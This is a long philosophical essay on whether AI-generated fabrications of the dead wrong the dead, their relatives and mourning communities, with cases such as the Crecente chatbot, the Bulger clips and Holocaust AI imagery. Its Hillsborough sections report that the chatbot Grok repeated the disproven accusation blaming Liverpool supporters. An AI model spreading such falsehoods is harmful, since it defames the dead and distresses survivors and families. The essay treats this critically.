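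Levenbook observes that people resist the idea of posthumous wrongs less than the idea of posthumous harms. Some defenders of posthumous harm build on this, arguing that harm best explains how we could wrong the dead. Heathwood points out that there are other explanations. Someone who ignores a dead man's request for cremation may be breaking a promise to him or violating his rights, and neither has to make his life go worse.

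Boonin's "posthumous wrongs thesis" depends on harm more than its name suggests. Nwabueze and White (2026) present it in *Privacy law and the dead* as the claim that an act done after a person's death can make that person's life go less well, in a way that gives others a moral reason not to do it. Boonin supports it with his argument about frustrated desires. Nwabueze and White apply it to someone who photographs a dead body and shares the picture on social media. Most people would not want that, so under the thesis the photographer harms and wrongs the person who died.

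In 1981, Ernest Partridge denied that anyone can harm the dead but still thought it wrong to slander them or ignore their wills. In his view, people can imagine the world after their death and care about it while they are alive. Alfred Nobel could plan his prizes because he trusted later generations to carry out his will, and each generation keeps that trust alive by honouring the one before it. Partridge foresaw the objection that decent people don't reason like this, but feel they owe it to a dead friend not to run him down in front of his widow. He replied that the friends are right to think so, but that their loyalty is justified because everyone benefits from living in a society where people feel it.

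This explains why slander is wrong but not how it wrongs George, because the living owe the duty to one another rather than to him. It also doesn't fit the children's case well, because people who recoil from a video mocking a murdered child are not worrying about whether later generations will honour their own wills.

If we owe something to the dead themselves, we again face the problem that they no longer exist. Heathwood notes that if a person has to exist at a time to be harmed at that time, they may also have to exist at that time for anyone to violate their rights. Taylor, whose book Olick reviewed, asserts that nobody can wrong the dead.

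Levenbook argues that a living person's right divides other people's conduct into what respects the right and what violates it. This division still applies to conduct after the person's death, unless some moral consideration cancels the right. She calls the limits that remain after death "residual boundaries". Suppose Marian, the murdered woman in the earlier example, had lent a friend her diary on condition that he never showed it to anyone. If he publishes it a week after her funeral, he breaks his agreement with her even though she is dead.

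Similar reasoning can apply to a young child. Someone who makes a sexualised video of a living two-year-old wrongs him, even if he never understands or hears of it. He must already have a claim of his own, separate from any claim of the adult he would become, because making the video would be just as wrong if he had only weeks to live. If some of the boundaries set by that claim remain after death, his death doesn't give strangers permission to make the video. This argument doesn't depend on his having wishes about the video or being made worse off by it.

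A sceptic can consistently hold that a promise may outlast the person who received it but that only a living person can have a claim against humiliation. On this view, posting the same video would wrong the boy the day before he died but not the day after. That is a lot to accept for the sake of a principle about when a person must exist to be wronged, particularly since the principle is most persuasive for harms such as pain.

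### Lies and a good name

Immanuel Kant argued in 1797 that the dead keep a right against lies. Mertens (2019), in *Bona Fama Defuncti in Kant’s Rechtslehre*, explains that Kant regarded a stain on a dead person's good name as a violation of that person's property. Kant wrote that someone who repeats an evil falsehood about him a century later "injures me right now". He also thought that anyone, related or not, may defend a dead person's reputation.

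Kant admitted that he could not show how such a right was possible. Sussman explains in *Adding Injury to Insult* that Kant placed it in the part of law that deals with what is "mine or yours", where a violation would normally call for compensation. But it is hard to see what a dead person could lose, or how anyone could compensate them. Mertens doesn't claim to make full sense of the position either.

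Even so, it fits Grok's Hillsborough posts closely, because the false accusation was against Liverpool's supporters, including those who died. If Kant was right, whoever is responsible for those posts wronged the people who died, and a stranger with no link to Liverpool has standing to object. But Kant's right protects only against falsehood, and he thought people could still make well-founded accusations against the dead. According to Sussman, Kant thought that taking malicious pleasure in exposing other people's faults breached only a duty of virtue, which concerns one's own character and which nobody else can claim as a right.

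Scarre, in *Speaking of the Dead* (2012), finds two ideas in Kant's brief discussion of slandering the dead. One is that people who take morality seriously should want to judge everyone correctly, including the dead. That gives us a reason to correct slanders even if no dead person can be wronged. The other is that slanderers do an injustice to the person they slander. To explain how, Scarre adopts Pitcher's view that the victim is the antemortem person, meaning the person as they were when alive. He imagines Professor Jones, who works all his life to be known as an honest scientist. After Jones dies, a jealous colleague, Dr Smith, persuades the world that he was a cheat. Jones was therefore pursuing a project while alive that was going to fail.

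Scarre then supposes that Jones never cared what people would say after he died. The slander would then defeat no interest of his and so would not harm him. Scarre leans towards the view that it would still wrong him, because telling an unflattering lie about another moral agent treats them with less respect than they are due, whether or not they mind. He makes a similar point about theft. Someone may not care about losing an old coat, say, but that doesn't entitle anyone to steal it.

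This part of Scarre's argument extends the duty to adults who left no wishes, or unusual ones, but it fits small children less well. A two-year-old is not yet a moral agent in Kant's sense and has had no chance to earn a good or bad reputation. His protection more likely comes from the simpler claim against humiliation that any living child has.

### Does the duty fade?

Many people feel that a scandalous lie about Diana, Princess of Wales, is worse than one about Cleopatra. Scarre thinks this is a mistake, once we set aside the distress to Diana's family. If the person wronged is the person who was once alive, then it doesn't matter how long ago she died. It also follows that when a dead woman's good name conflicts with a living man's amusement, we are weighing the interests of two living people, one of whom lived earlier. Scarre thinks the case for slandering the dead to entertain the living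 is very weak.

He makes an exception for people who did not care about their reputation in the distant future. He thinks most people care what their friends and family will think of them but give little thought to strangers centuries later. He doubts that Richard III, the English king killed in 1485, cared about twenty-first-century opinion, though a society with more than four thousand members defends his name. This may give later generations more freedom, but only because of what the dead person cared about while alive.

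That exception is hard to reconcile with Scarre's conclusion about the indifferent professor. If a lie can wrong Jones, who never cared about his reputation, it can also wrong Richard III long after the period he cared about. Shakespeare's portrait of a murderous hunchback would then wrong the king to the extent that it is false. Most people will find it hard to believe that this wrong is as serious as inventing an affair for Renée Good in the month she was killed.

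Scarre could be right that the dead do not lose their standing over time, because the need to guess could explain why more invention is acceptable about people who died long ago. Historians and dramatists have to guess to write about a medieval king at all, and their guesses have value, but they don't need to guess about a woman whose family and friends they can still ask. Time can therefore excuse more invention about the dead without making contempt for them more acceptable. For example, jokes about how the passengers died at Munich in 1958 have not become useful to historians.

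### What fabrication adds

The fabrications combine offences that can occur separately. The pictures of the two Cleveland officers were false but kind. Someone could also be cruel without lying, for example by setting the true details of a fatal crash to comic music. Kant's right would not forbid that post, and even his duty of virtue does not quite cover it, because mocking how someone died doesn't expose a fault of theirs. The objection has to be that the maker treats a person's death as a toy, which is disrespectful even when every detail is true. Sexualised images are disrespectful in the same way, and they usually contain no claim that anyone could correct.

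Putting words in a dead person's mouth, which Julie Carpenter called ventriloquism, is a further wrong. People control how they present themselves largely by deciding what to say and do, and someone who takes over their likeness overrides those decisions. The invented emergency call in Asiah Kudi's name wronged her in this way, though it didn't insult her.

Permission can remove this wrong, which suggests that it is distinct from mere falsehood. *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?* (Burkett, 2026) discusses Val Kilmer, an American actor who died in 2025 and whom generative AI will recreate in the film *As Deep as the Grave*. Kilmer accepted the role five years before his death but became too ill to shoot a scene, and the director says the family told him that Kilmer wanted to be part of the film. The performance will be entirely synthetic, but on the desire-frustration account it does not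 harm Kilmer.

Burkett doubts that wishes can settle such cases, because people change their minds. Someone might want cremation all their life and switch to burial in the last five minutes, or change their mind daily and die on a day when they prefer burial. It is unclear which wish determines what is good for them. A view based on rights has less trouble here. Most legal systems let people replace an old will with a new one, and executors follow the latest valid version without asking which would have made the person's life go better. Permission to use a likeness could work the same way. It would also have limits, since an actor who agrees to play one part hasn't agreed to whatever a stranger might make his likeness say.

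### What a label can do

Viewers can learn from an "AI-generated" label how a picture was made, but not whether the events in it happened. If TikTok had labelled the video about Renée Good's supposed affair, viewers would have learned that the newsreader was synthetic. They could still have believed the story, because a synthetic newsreader can also read true news. Grok's posts about Hillsborough appeared under the chatbot's name, so readers already knew that a machine had written them, but the accusation was still false.

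A more specific label, such as "this never happened", would remove most of the lie, but some of it might remain. Peter Shaffer's 1979 play *Amadeus* presents the composer Antonio Salieri as Mozart's jealous murderer. Audiences know they are watching a drama, but Scarre still thinks Shaffer was cavalier with Salieri's good name. An invented scene can shape what people think of someone even when they know it is invented, especially if they know nothing else about the person, as is true of most people who come across a crime victim online.

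Labels help more when a fake puts words in a dead person's mouth, because they remind viewers that the words are the maker's. A label may be enough for a harmless scene, such as Tupac Shakur living quietly in Cuba, but not for a degrading one. Someone who abuses a comatose patient wrongs her just as much if he is honest about it, and the same is true of someone who makes a degrading picture of the dead. Labeling a picture of Renée Good in a bikini as fake would correct a belief that hardly anyone held, and the picture would still be insulting.

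## What do these fabrications do to the bereaved?

An "AI-generated" label does little for the family of the person in the video, because they already knew it was fake. The problem of the missing subject doesn't arise for the bereaved, because they are alive. They come across the material or hear about it, and it can make their lives worse in a way that even a hedonist would count. The open questions are how badly it hurts them and whether the hurt gives them a complaint of their own.

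### What relatives have said

Drew Crecente woke early on 2 October 2024 to a Google alert about his daughter Jennifer Ann, whom an ex-boyfriend had shot dead in Austin, Texas, in 2006, when she was 18. The alert led him to Character.AI, a website where users make chatbots with any name, picture and personality. Someone had made one with Jennifer's name and yearbook photograph. Its profile showed at least 69 chats, according to Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (2024).

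The chatbot's profile described Crecente's murdered daughter, as if she were alive, as a journalist who covered video games. Crecente thought an AI-written biography might have confused her with her uncle Brian, a former reporter who founded the games site Kotaku. He said in The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) that the errors were beside the point. He was distressed that a company was hosting a chatbot in his daughter's name and might be making money from it. "My pulse was racing," he said, and he described looking for a big red button that would make it stop. He told Business Insider that he also felt sorrow at being "confronted with this terrible trauma" again.

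Jennifer's father called the chatbot "a new low", even though its profile did not mock or degrade her. Vincent Conitzer, who works on AI ethics at Oxford University, told Business Insider that it was "not quite impersonation", because visitors could apparently see that they were dealing with an AI.

Denise Fergus, James Bulger's mother, said in 2023 that she had no problem with people telling her son's story, but that the AI clips on TikTok were forcing her to relive his murder. She was disgusted to see "a dead child's face" speaking about it, according to The Independent's *James Bulger’s mother hits out at ‘disgusting’ AI videos of murdered son*. In one clip, a childlike voice said that he could have been alive if his mother had turned right instead of left. Fergus had once named that turn as one of her biggest regrets, according to the news site OODA Loop (2023). When her husband asked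 the maker to take the clips down, the maker replied that they meant no offence and wanted to stop such a thing happening again. Two years later, she told the BBC about newer clips, "It plays on your mind."

In 2023, during a strike by Hollywood actors, Zelda Williams called AI versions of her father, Robin Williams, "personally disturbing". After Sora 2 was released, people began sending them to her. She objected that this was not what he would have wanted (Smith, 2025, *Zelda Williams says ‘stop sending me AI videos of Dad’*) and asked people to "stop doing this to him and to me" (Daily Dot). Ilyasah Shabazz found the clips of her father, Malcolm X, "deeply disrespectful and hurtful" (People of Color in Tech, 2025) and asked why developers did not show the care "they'd want for their own families" (Engadget, *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*). Bernice King, whose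 father, Martin Luther King Jr., was the subject of many more clips, told her followers that much of the material was "foolishness" (Fortune, 2025).

All five spoke to journalists or posted in public, and three of them are the daughters of famous men. Relatives who never saw such a clip, or were not bothered by one, have no reason to come forward, and others may find it too painful to discuss. The testimony therefore shows that the distress can be severe and can come decades after a death, but it gives little evidence of how many relatives feel it or how long it lasts.

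### What researchers have measured

Researchers do not appear to have studied relatives who came across a stranger's AI fabrication of someone they had lost. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) notes that little empirical work exists even on how people experience chatbots they choose to use in mourning. In that study, 16 people talked to two versions of a simulated loved one, while a hidden human operator helped to produce the replies. Shi and DiFranzo also leave open how such services affect their users.

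The closest survey covered people who lived through terrorist attacks. The campaign group Survivors Against Terror ran it with researchers in Wales, and Cardiff University's *Terror survivors face trolling, abuse and harm on social media* (2025) summarises the results. Of the respondents, 67% had seen social media content about the attack, and 97% of those found it harmful or troubling. A quarter said someone had manipulated their personal photographs, and 35% had found their stories in conspiracy theories. For 81%, the harmful effects of social media and press coverage lasted for years.

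In the same survey, 17% reported malicious messages. These included hate speech and death threats as well as pictures of dead relatives, so the figure does not show how many people received pictures of their dead. The university's summary gives no sample size, and many respondents will have survived an attack without losing anyone. The figure for manipulated photographs also does not separate AI from older editing tools.

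Earlier surveys asked about journalists. In 2021 Survivors Against Terror questioned 116 survivors of attacks such as the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017. *Reporting on terror attacks* (Julian) reports that 59% had experienced what they considered media intrusion, about half of it within 24 hours. In ITV News' *Terrorist attack survivors call for new media code to protect relatives* (2021), Figen Murray, whose son died at the Arena, said that a journalist told her 16-year-old daughter of the death before the family knew. Around half of the survey's respondents had asked someone for help stopping the intrusion, and none knew of the formal channels for doing so. Nieman Reports' *Journalists Can Do Better Covering Mass Shootings* describes a US survey of more than 165 survivors from 48 communities that had suffered mass shootings, in which 47% of those who dealt with the media felt exploited.

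The distress can last for years after the news. Five years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a support centre in New York surveyed 500 relatives of the victims and first responders. Three-quarters said that coverage was still adding to the emotional distress of adults and children, according to The Washington Times (2006). They named films and continuing news reports as the worst sources. Only 5% called these important "so people will remember".

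Most of that coverage was broadly accurate and had some public purpose. Invented scenes with no such purpose probably hurt people at least as much, though nobody has tested this. The comparison is limited because 55% of respondents in the 2021 survey had at least some good experiences of working with the media. A journalist can ring a family, listen and correct a mistake, whereas the strangers who animate murder victims rarely speak to the family.

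Evidence on deliberate abuse of mourners comes mainly from reports of particular campaigns. *Nova survivors trolled by torrent of online abuse linked to Iran* (Ben-David, 2026) describes networks of automated accounts on X and TikTok that targeted former hostages and bereaved people after the attack on Israel's Nova music festival on 7 October 2023. Strangers also post abuse among the condolences on memorial pages, but the Cardiff figures do not separate this from other kinds of trolling. It is therefore uncertain how often the families of murder victims face such abuse and how it affects them.

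### How the injury happens

Some relatives suffer because people send them these fabrications. Zelda Williams wrote that some senders believed she would want to see the clips and that others might be trying to troll her. Even when the sender means well, she has to look at her dead father doing something he never did. A sender who wants to hurt a relative no longer has to find a cruel picture, because a generator can make one to order.

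Others come across it by accident. Crecente found the chatbot through the Google alert he had set up to follow mentions of his daughter and of the nonprofit he founded in her name, which campaigns against teen dating violence. Sue Morris, who directs bereavement services at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, told Business Insider that unexpectedly seeing a dead relative's likeness hits hard even after many years.

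Mourners would lose a lot by staying offline. *Five reasons for using social media among young terror survivors* (Nilsen, Hafstad and colleagues, 2018) draws on 112 interviews with survivors of the 2011 massacre on the Norwegian island of Utøya, held 14 to 15 months later. The survivors used social media to mourn, support one another, swap information and argue about the attack. Platforms choose what to show people partly based on what they have looked at before, so a mother who searches for tributes to her son may well be shown fabricated clips of him too.

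A fabricated scene may also change what relatives picture when they think of the person. Few parents of murdered children saw what happened, so most have no memory of their own to set against an animated version. A picture can intrude even on someone who knows that it is false, as when Fergus says that the image "stays with you".

It is unknown whether such images can also turn into false memories. The nearest evidence comes from *Remember You* (2026), for which Li and Lan interviewed 26 users of deadbots, chatbots that simulate a dead person. At first the chatbots reinforced and idealised users' memories, but later the new AI-made memories blurred with real ones. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, one user warned another who was grieving that a chatbot might overwrite their real memories. These people chose to use a chatbot, and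 Li and Lan's interviewees shaped theirs over time. Someone who stumbles on a clip may watch it only once, which should make confusion less likely, but the clip may show the death itself.

A relative who never watches the video can still reasonably fear that other people believe it. In 2022, King's College London researchers found that 19% of people in the UK thought victims of terror attacks there were not telling the truth about what had happened to them. The researchers also found that 14% thought it definitely or probably true that the Manchester Arena bombing involved "crisis actors", people who only pretended to be hurt or killed. More than 4,000 people took part, according to BBC's *The UK terror survivors tracked down by 'disaster trolls'*, which also describes survivors who feared for their safety because online abuse had begun to affect their lives offline. The survey predates today's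 video generators and does not show where the beliefs came from. But anyone who has had to convince a sceptical stranger that their child died would have good reason to dread realistic footage that contradicts them.

Finally, relatives lose control over how the public remembers the person, which many have spent years trying to shape. Both of Jennifer Crecente's parents started organisations in her name. When her father, Drew, asked Character.AI to remove the chatbot and keep its records of who had made it, he received an automated reply with a case number. His brother Brian complained to almost 31,000 followers on X, and within an hour and a half the company replied there that it had removed the chatbot. Drew Crecente pointed out that families without a relative who has such a following are left with "no recourse". Martin Luther King's estate had more success, and OpenAI blocked videos of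 him about three weeks after the Sora app's launch, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* reports.

His complaint fits what Shi and DiFranzo found when they widened their audit to 93 systems, including pet memorials, companion chatbots and voice tools. In 82 of them, the public pages gave little or no information about how to object or seek redress. The audit did not test whether complaints succeed, and some companies may handle them well in private. But a parent who has never had an account can rely only on the public pages.

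### Is the anguish a mistake?

A sceptic about posthumous wrongs could accept all this and still think that relatives have misunderstood their situation. Fergus is upset on James's behalf. If nobody can wrong the dead, the clips have not wronged James, and she is like a man who is furious about an insult to his friend that nobody uttered. We would feel sorry for him and try to correct him, but we wouldn't blame anyone for the insult. On this view her distress is derivative, so it has no more force as a complaint than the supposed wrong to James.

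An essay from Dakota Digital Academy applies this reasoning to the Crecente chatbot. On the Epicurean view, a chatbot cannot harm the dead, and it is irrational to dread what may happen to the things we leave behind. Mourners sincerely believe the opposite. The essay tries to reconcile these views through the idea of a "socially embedded person", made up of someone's relationships, works and possessions, and what other people remember and think about them. Much of this survives death. Jennifer's father helps sustain what survives of her through his memories and his charity, and a chatbot that put off donors or made people think less of her would damage it.

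Like Dees's idea that a life goes on existing as a whole, the proposal leaves it unclear why damage to something without a mind should be bad for Jennifer. But it describes her father's stake well. He helped make what the chatbot interfered with, so the injury is partly to his own work and his relationship with her, and he is alive to suffer it.

Crecente's distress doesn't have to rest on a theory about the dead either. He preserved his daughter's bedroom and re-created it when he moved house, and presumably he doesn't expect her to use it. Psychologists call the ties that mourners maintain with the dead "continuing bonds", and Shi and DiFranzo conclude from their research that it would be too hasty to call such ties unhealthy. If he isn't mistaken to go on loving his dead daughter, it is hard to see why he would be mistaken to recoil when a stranger puts her face on a product. His recoil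 doesn't prove that anyone wronged Jennifer, but he could have a complaint even if she has none.

Some makers and senders also aim at the living. Anyone who sends a grieving woman a mocking video of her father is harassing her, and she can object to that whatever she thinks about the metaphysics of death. The line about turning left is a harder case. The maker said they meant no offence and may have seen it as a sad detail, but in it a murdered boy tells his mother that he would have lived if she had gone the other way. This reply does not cover everyone, since whoever made Jennifer's chatbot may never have thought about her father.

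Mourners' suffering counts even if the belief behind it is false. People who panic at a false fire alarm are really afraid, and someone who set it off for fun can't excuse it by saying there was no fire. Philosophers who accept the experience requirement, the view that only felt experience can make a life go worse, cannot easily dismiss this distress. It can also be dangerous. In *The experiences of people bereaved by suicide regarding the press reporting*, Gregory, Stevenson and colleagues (2020) point out that people bereaved by suicide are at increased risk of suicide themselves, and that guidelines for journalists aim partly to protect them.

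Distress alone is not enough to condemn something, though, because many acceptable things cause it. The relatives surveyed in 2006 found continuing news of the September 11 attacks painful, but nobody concludes that newspapers should have stopped reporting on them. A father may be ashamed and hurt when a truthful biography reveals that his dead son was gay, but the biographer has no duty to keep silent. Relatives also disagree with one another. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) recounts that when the engineer Eugenia Kuyda released a public chatbot of her best friend Roman, who had died in an accident, his friends and family had mixed reactions. Jemimah Steinfeld, who heads the free-expression group Index on Censorship, sympathised with Fergus but warned the BBC that new restrictions on AI content might catch legitimate videos.

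This objection defeats the claim that distress always amounts to a wrong, but it is compatible with a more modest one. Distress is a harm to the relative, and whether it is also a wrong depends largely on how good a reason the maker had for causing or risking it. The reporters who covered September 11 had a good reason. Whoever made Jennifer's chatbot had almost none, because a guide to video games would have worked just as well under an invented name. The man behind the fire alarm has even less justification, as does anyone who jokes about a shooting in the victim's own voice, since both either aim to cause distress or accept it for the sake of a laugh. The maker of the Bulger clips said they were meant to prevent such crimes, but a narrator could have served that purpose without James's face, and his mother had said that she had no problem with people telling the story.

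The test is less decisive for well-meant fabrications. In July 2026 an AI video showed two dead Argentine television personalities, Jorge Guinzburg and Ernestina Pais, in an imaginary reunion. The video was intended as a tribute but distressed Guinzburg's daughter Malena, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Causes Emotional Distress to Family Member*. It may also have pleased people who remembered the two fondly. Her distress probably does not justify banning such tributes, but it gives future makers a reason to ask the family first, which would take little effort.

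## Can a whole community of mourners be wronged?

Whoever made the video reuniting Jorge Guinzburg and Ernestina Pais could have asked Guinzburg's daughter first. Nobody could ask everyone who mourns the Hillsborough dead, because the mourners include 97 families, the survivors of the crush and many thousands of Liverpool supporters, some of them born after 1989. Any of them may feel what Jennifer Crecente's father felt. It is less obvious that someone could wrong them as a group. A group has no feelings apart from those of its members, so once we have counted each person's distress, there may seem to be no further wrong to the group.

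If something is left, it must be something the members share and none of them owns alone. A stranger's post cannot make their shared loss any larger, but it could damage the public record of how the 97 died, or the standing of the people who mourn them.

### How the blame began

On 15 April 1989, at an FA Cup semi-final between Liverpool and Nottingham Forest in Sheffield, a crush trapped hundreds of Liverpool supporters against steel fences. The police had opened a gate, but that afternoon the officer in command, Chief Superintendent David Duckenfield, told football officials that supporters had forced their way into the ground. Television and radio repeated his claim, which he later admitted was a lie. The chief constable corrected it the same evening, but newspapers still printed it the next day, according to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England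 and Wales. Days later *The Sun* published lurid allegations about the supporters' behaviour. The IOPC found little or no evidence for any of them.

South Yorkshire Police and its lawyers reviewed every officer's written account before submitting it to the public inquiry, and amended 327. They removed every reference to officers monitoring the pens where people died, or closing the tunnel that led to them. Before the first inquests, the force looked for witnesses to drunkenness as part of a strategy that, in its solicitor's words, was "to bring out the issue of drink-related hooliganism". The IOPC concluded that the force had deliberately tried to deflect blame, although the law allowed it to present its case selectively.

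The public inquiry rejected the accusation against supporters, and in 2012 an independent panel found that none of them was responsible in any way, as the IOPC's *Hillsborough investigation* records. In 2016 an inquest jury decided by seven votes to two that the 96 people who had died by then had been unlawfully killed. (A 97th died of his injuries in 2021.) According to Solicitors Journal's *Hillsborough* (2016), the jurors agreed unanimously that supporters' behaviour had not contributed to the danger. Families in the courtroom applauded that answer, as Liverpool FC's *Hillsborough inquests* describes. On 2 December 2025, the IOPC's *New Hillsborough report* again called the allegations "repeatedly disproven", but Grok repeated them three months later.

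Readers learn little from a vulgar joke about the disaster except that somebody finds the deaths funny. The false blame, however, is a claim of fact that someone too young to remember 1989 may well believe, and it presents survivors as culprits. It is aimed at all of them but names nobody, so no survivor can show that it refers to him in particular. Anyone who repeats it, knowingly or not, also passes on a story that police officers spread to protect themselves.

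No family could have corrected the record alone, and the correction would be of little use to any of them unless the public generally accepted it. Because people do accept it, a mother can mention that her son died at Hillsborough without having to defend him. Damaging the record therefore damages something the mourners hold jointly. The official findings still stand, though, and nobody seems to have measured whether Grok's posts changed anyone's mind. A few posts probably did little damage, but a chatbot can repeat the same accusation to everyone who asks it to write abuse.

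### Victims who never existed

The Holocaust has a far larger record, and the fabrications that worry its custodians often show nobody in particular. Daily Tribune's *AI slop presents revisionist Holocaust take* (2026) reports that early examples appeared in spring 2025, and that by the end of that year some sites were showing such content once a minute. The pictures include crying children behind barbed wire and emotional meetings between prisoners and their liberators. If no such child existed, nobody's wishes are frustrated and no parent recognises the face, so the picture has no identifiable victim under theories about the antemortem person or the bereaved.

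German memorial institutions objected to these pictures in the Foundation of Hamburg Memorials and Learning Centres' *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), an open letter whose first signatories include the memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald and Dachau. They said that content farms use the Holocaust's emotional force to earn advertising money, while others want to blur the facts or swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. They also said that people who see many such images come to doubt authentic documents. They did not oppose AI in historical education, but they wanted platforms to look for distortions without waiting for complaints and to stop paying the accounts that post them. Germany's government backed the demand for platforms to act, according to CTV News' *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery*.

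Some of the pictures would look harmless to anyone who did not know the history. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial, told CBS News (2026) about images of well-fed prisoners, which suggest that conditions in the camps were not so bad. A fake image of a starving child can also do damage, because Holocaust deniers can expose it and use it to cast doubt on genuine photographs. The Auschwitz museum's deputy spokesman gave a similar warning about invented pictures of victims on Facebook, according to JNS's *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims*.

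Survivors and descendants lose most from this, as they rely on the evidence whenever someone tells them the murders did not happen. Wagner sees the effects of trivialisation and denial in some young visitors, particularly those from parts of rural eastern Germany where far-right thinking is dominant. This doesn't show how much AI images contribute, since those visitors could have picked up the same attitudes at home.

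### Who has to remember?

A record needs people to keep it, and philosophers disagree about who has a duty to do so. In *The Ethics of Memory*, the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit distinguishes thick relations with family, friends and nation from thin relations with strangers. In *Thick and Thin*, an interview in Dissent, he calls the duty to remember ethical rather than moral, meaning that people owe it only within thick relations. On this view, a Liverpool supporter who stopped caring about the 97 Hillsborough victims might be failing other supporters, but someone in Osaka who has never heard of the disaster would not be failing anyone.

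Margalit makes an exception for gross crimes against humanity, which he thinks everyone has a moral duty to remember. According to a review from the Hoover Institution, his reason is that remembering past genocides helps prevent new ones. On this view, strangers have a duty to remember the Holocaust but not a stadium disaster. But Margalit also treats lying as a moral matter, because people can lie to those they have no ties with. A company with no connection to Liverpool may have no duty to commemorate Hillsborough, but it still has a duty not to spread falsehoods about it.

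In *The Moral Demands of Memory* (2008), the American philosopher Jeffrey Blustein argues that the living can owe remembrance to the dead themselves. He also argues that bearing witness to a wrong can matter even when it changes nothing, because it affirms that the victims counted. If so, the Hillsborough campaigners acted for the 97 as well as for one another, and whoever revives the old story works against both the dead and the campaigners.

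Neither philosopher makes clear who belongs to a mourning community or who may speak for it, and the Hoover reviewer found Margalit vague about this. The membership of a football club's support is harder to define than that of a family, and members of any community can disagree about what the dead require. Margalit recalls that after the Holocaust his mother thought the remaining Jews should devote themselves to remembrance, while his father wanted a community that looked to the future and was not "governed from mass graves". A rule that let any offended member veto any depiction would settle that argument in favour of one side.

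Some communities have rules about depicting the dead. In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, people avoid showing images of someone who has recently died or saying their name, often until the family allows it, though customs vary. Australian broadcasters commonly show a warning before programmes that may contain such images. Even a flattering, accurate portrait can break these rules. An outsider may not be bound by the custom, but one who knows about it and still generates the dead person's face without good reason treats the mourners' wishes as if they did not matter.

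### Lynching photographs and equal standing

A true image can also be used against a community. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People counted 4,743 known deaths by lynching in the United States between 1882 and 1968, most of them of Black Americans, according to the art history site Smarthistory. Smarthistory explains that the original viewers of lynching photographs took them to mean that justice had been done. Postcards made from the photographs spread the spectacle far beyond the place of the killing, according to the history site Not Even Past. The information scholar Tonia Sutherland, whom Mantzarlis quotes, calls lynching "a lucrative photographic endeavor" and mentions white people who sent pictures of themselves posing with the corpses.

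The way people used these photographs was an insult even when the photographs showed the scene accurately, and it reached beyond the dead man and his family. Any Black person who saw such a card learned that white neighbours could kill someone like them and be proud of it.

In 1955 Mamie Till Mobley chose an open casket for her 14-year-old son Emmett, whom white men had murdered, because she wanted the country to see what they had done to him. Word In Black's *Resurrecting the Black Body* (2023), an article with the same title as Sutherland's book, connects her decision to a habit of separating "the Black Body" from a person's life. She wanted people to see a boy, whereas lynching postcards made trophies of the dead. The difference is partly in who decides to show the dead, and why. Digital copies make it harder to control who sees the dead, and why, because a picture released as evidence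 can circulate indefinitely among people who enjoy it. Sutherland's *Making a Killing* (2017) contrasts the permanence of online records of Black Americans' deaths with a right to be forgotten.

Generative AI can reuse such a death without copying any picture of it. The video that put an officer's knee on Renée Good's neck mocked her, and it also turned the killing of George Floyd into a stock joke that demeans people who may never have heard of Good.

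The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives the most useful account of what such material attacks in *Dignity and Defamation*, his 2009 Holmes Lectures. He argues that it attacks dignity, by which he means a person's basic standing as an equal member of society. Publishing the claim that members of a racial group are criminals or animals attacks the standing of every member, because it makes membership itself a mark against them. A group libel therefore wrongs many individuals at once, through something they have in common. Waldron doesn't think that a group has a life of its own that can go badly, and he writes that "the concern in the end is individualistic".

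Courts have long struggled with accusations against groups that name no individual. In 1732 an English pamphleteer accused Jews newly arrived from Portugal of burning a woman and her baby, and his defence was that no particular person could claim an injury. The court thought it dangerous to let him go unpunished, because he was inciting a mob. In an 1868 case about charges of cowardice against a company of Civil War soldiers, New Hampshire's highest court suggested that the state might be able to prosecute even if no single soldier could sue. In a 1952 dissent from a ruling that upheld a man's conviction over a racist leaflet, US Supreme Court Justice Hugo Black wrote that criminal libel protected individuals, not "huge groups". Waldron finds it perverse that defaming more people should give the speaker more protection, though he accepts that American courts would probably side with Black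 today.

The Hillsborough accusation did lower people's standing in 1989. Many supporters recalled detectives from West Midlands Police, the force investigating the disaster, questioning them at length about drink. According to the IOPC, the head of the criminal investigation had decided by July that alcohol was a key factor, and appears to have kept that view. Survivors who should have been treated as witnesses were questioned as if they were suspects. Waldron's argument fits the 2026 posts less well. He is concerned with vulnerable minorities whose equality is recent and fragile, and Liverpool supporters do not now risk losing their place as citizens because of a chatbot's posts, even though it also insulted their city.

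Critics doubt that speech has such power even over minorities. *Hate Speech, Dignity and Self-Respect* objects that citizens' standing has many sources besides speech, and argues that much of the harm is to self-respect. Simpson (2013), in *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech*, finds plausible insights in Waldron's description of how social hierarchies work, but a description of a whole hierarchy doesn't show how much any one insult contributes to it. The postcards had such force partly because the mobs behind them usually went unpunished.

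### Is it only offence?

A sceptic can say that a mourning community is just a number of upset people, and that nobody has a right not to be offended. Waldron agrees with the second point, even when the attack is on people's deepest convictions. He would let critics attack the Prophet Muhammad or the Koran, but would forbid the claim that all Muslims are terrorists. By the same distinction, Liverpool supporters cannot complain that they are wronged when someone criticises their club or finds their ceremonies sentimental, but they can when someone says that they killed their own friends.

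Another critic of Waldron argues in Eurozine's *The harm of hate speech legislation* that prosecutions bring hateful speech a wider audience, and that public scrutiny usually exposes how absurd such speech is. Scrutiny did eventually expose the lie about Hillsborough, but the jury's finding came 27 years after the disaster, and bereaved families did much of the work.

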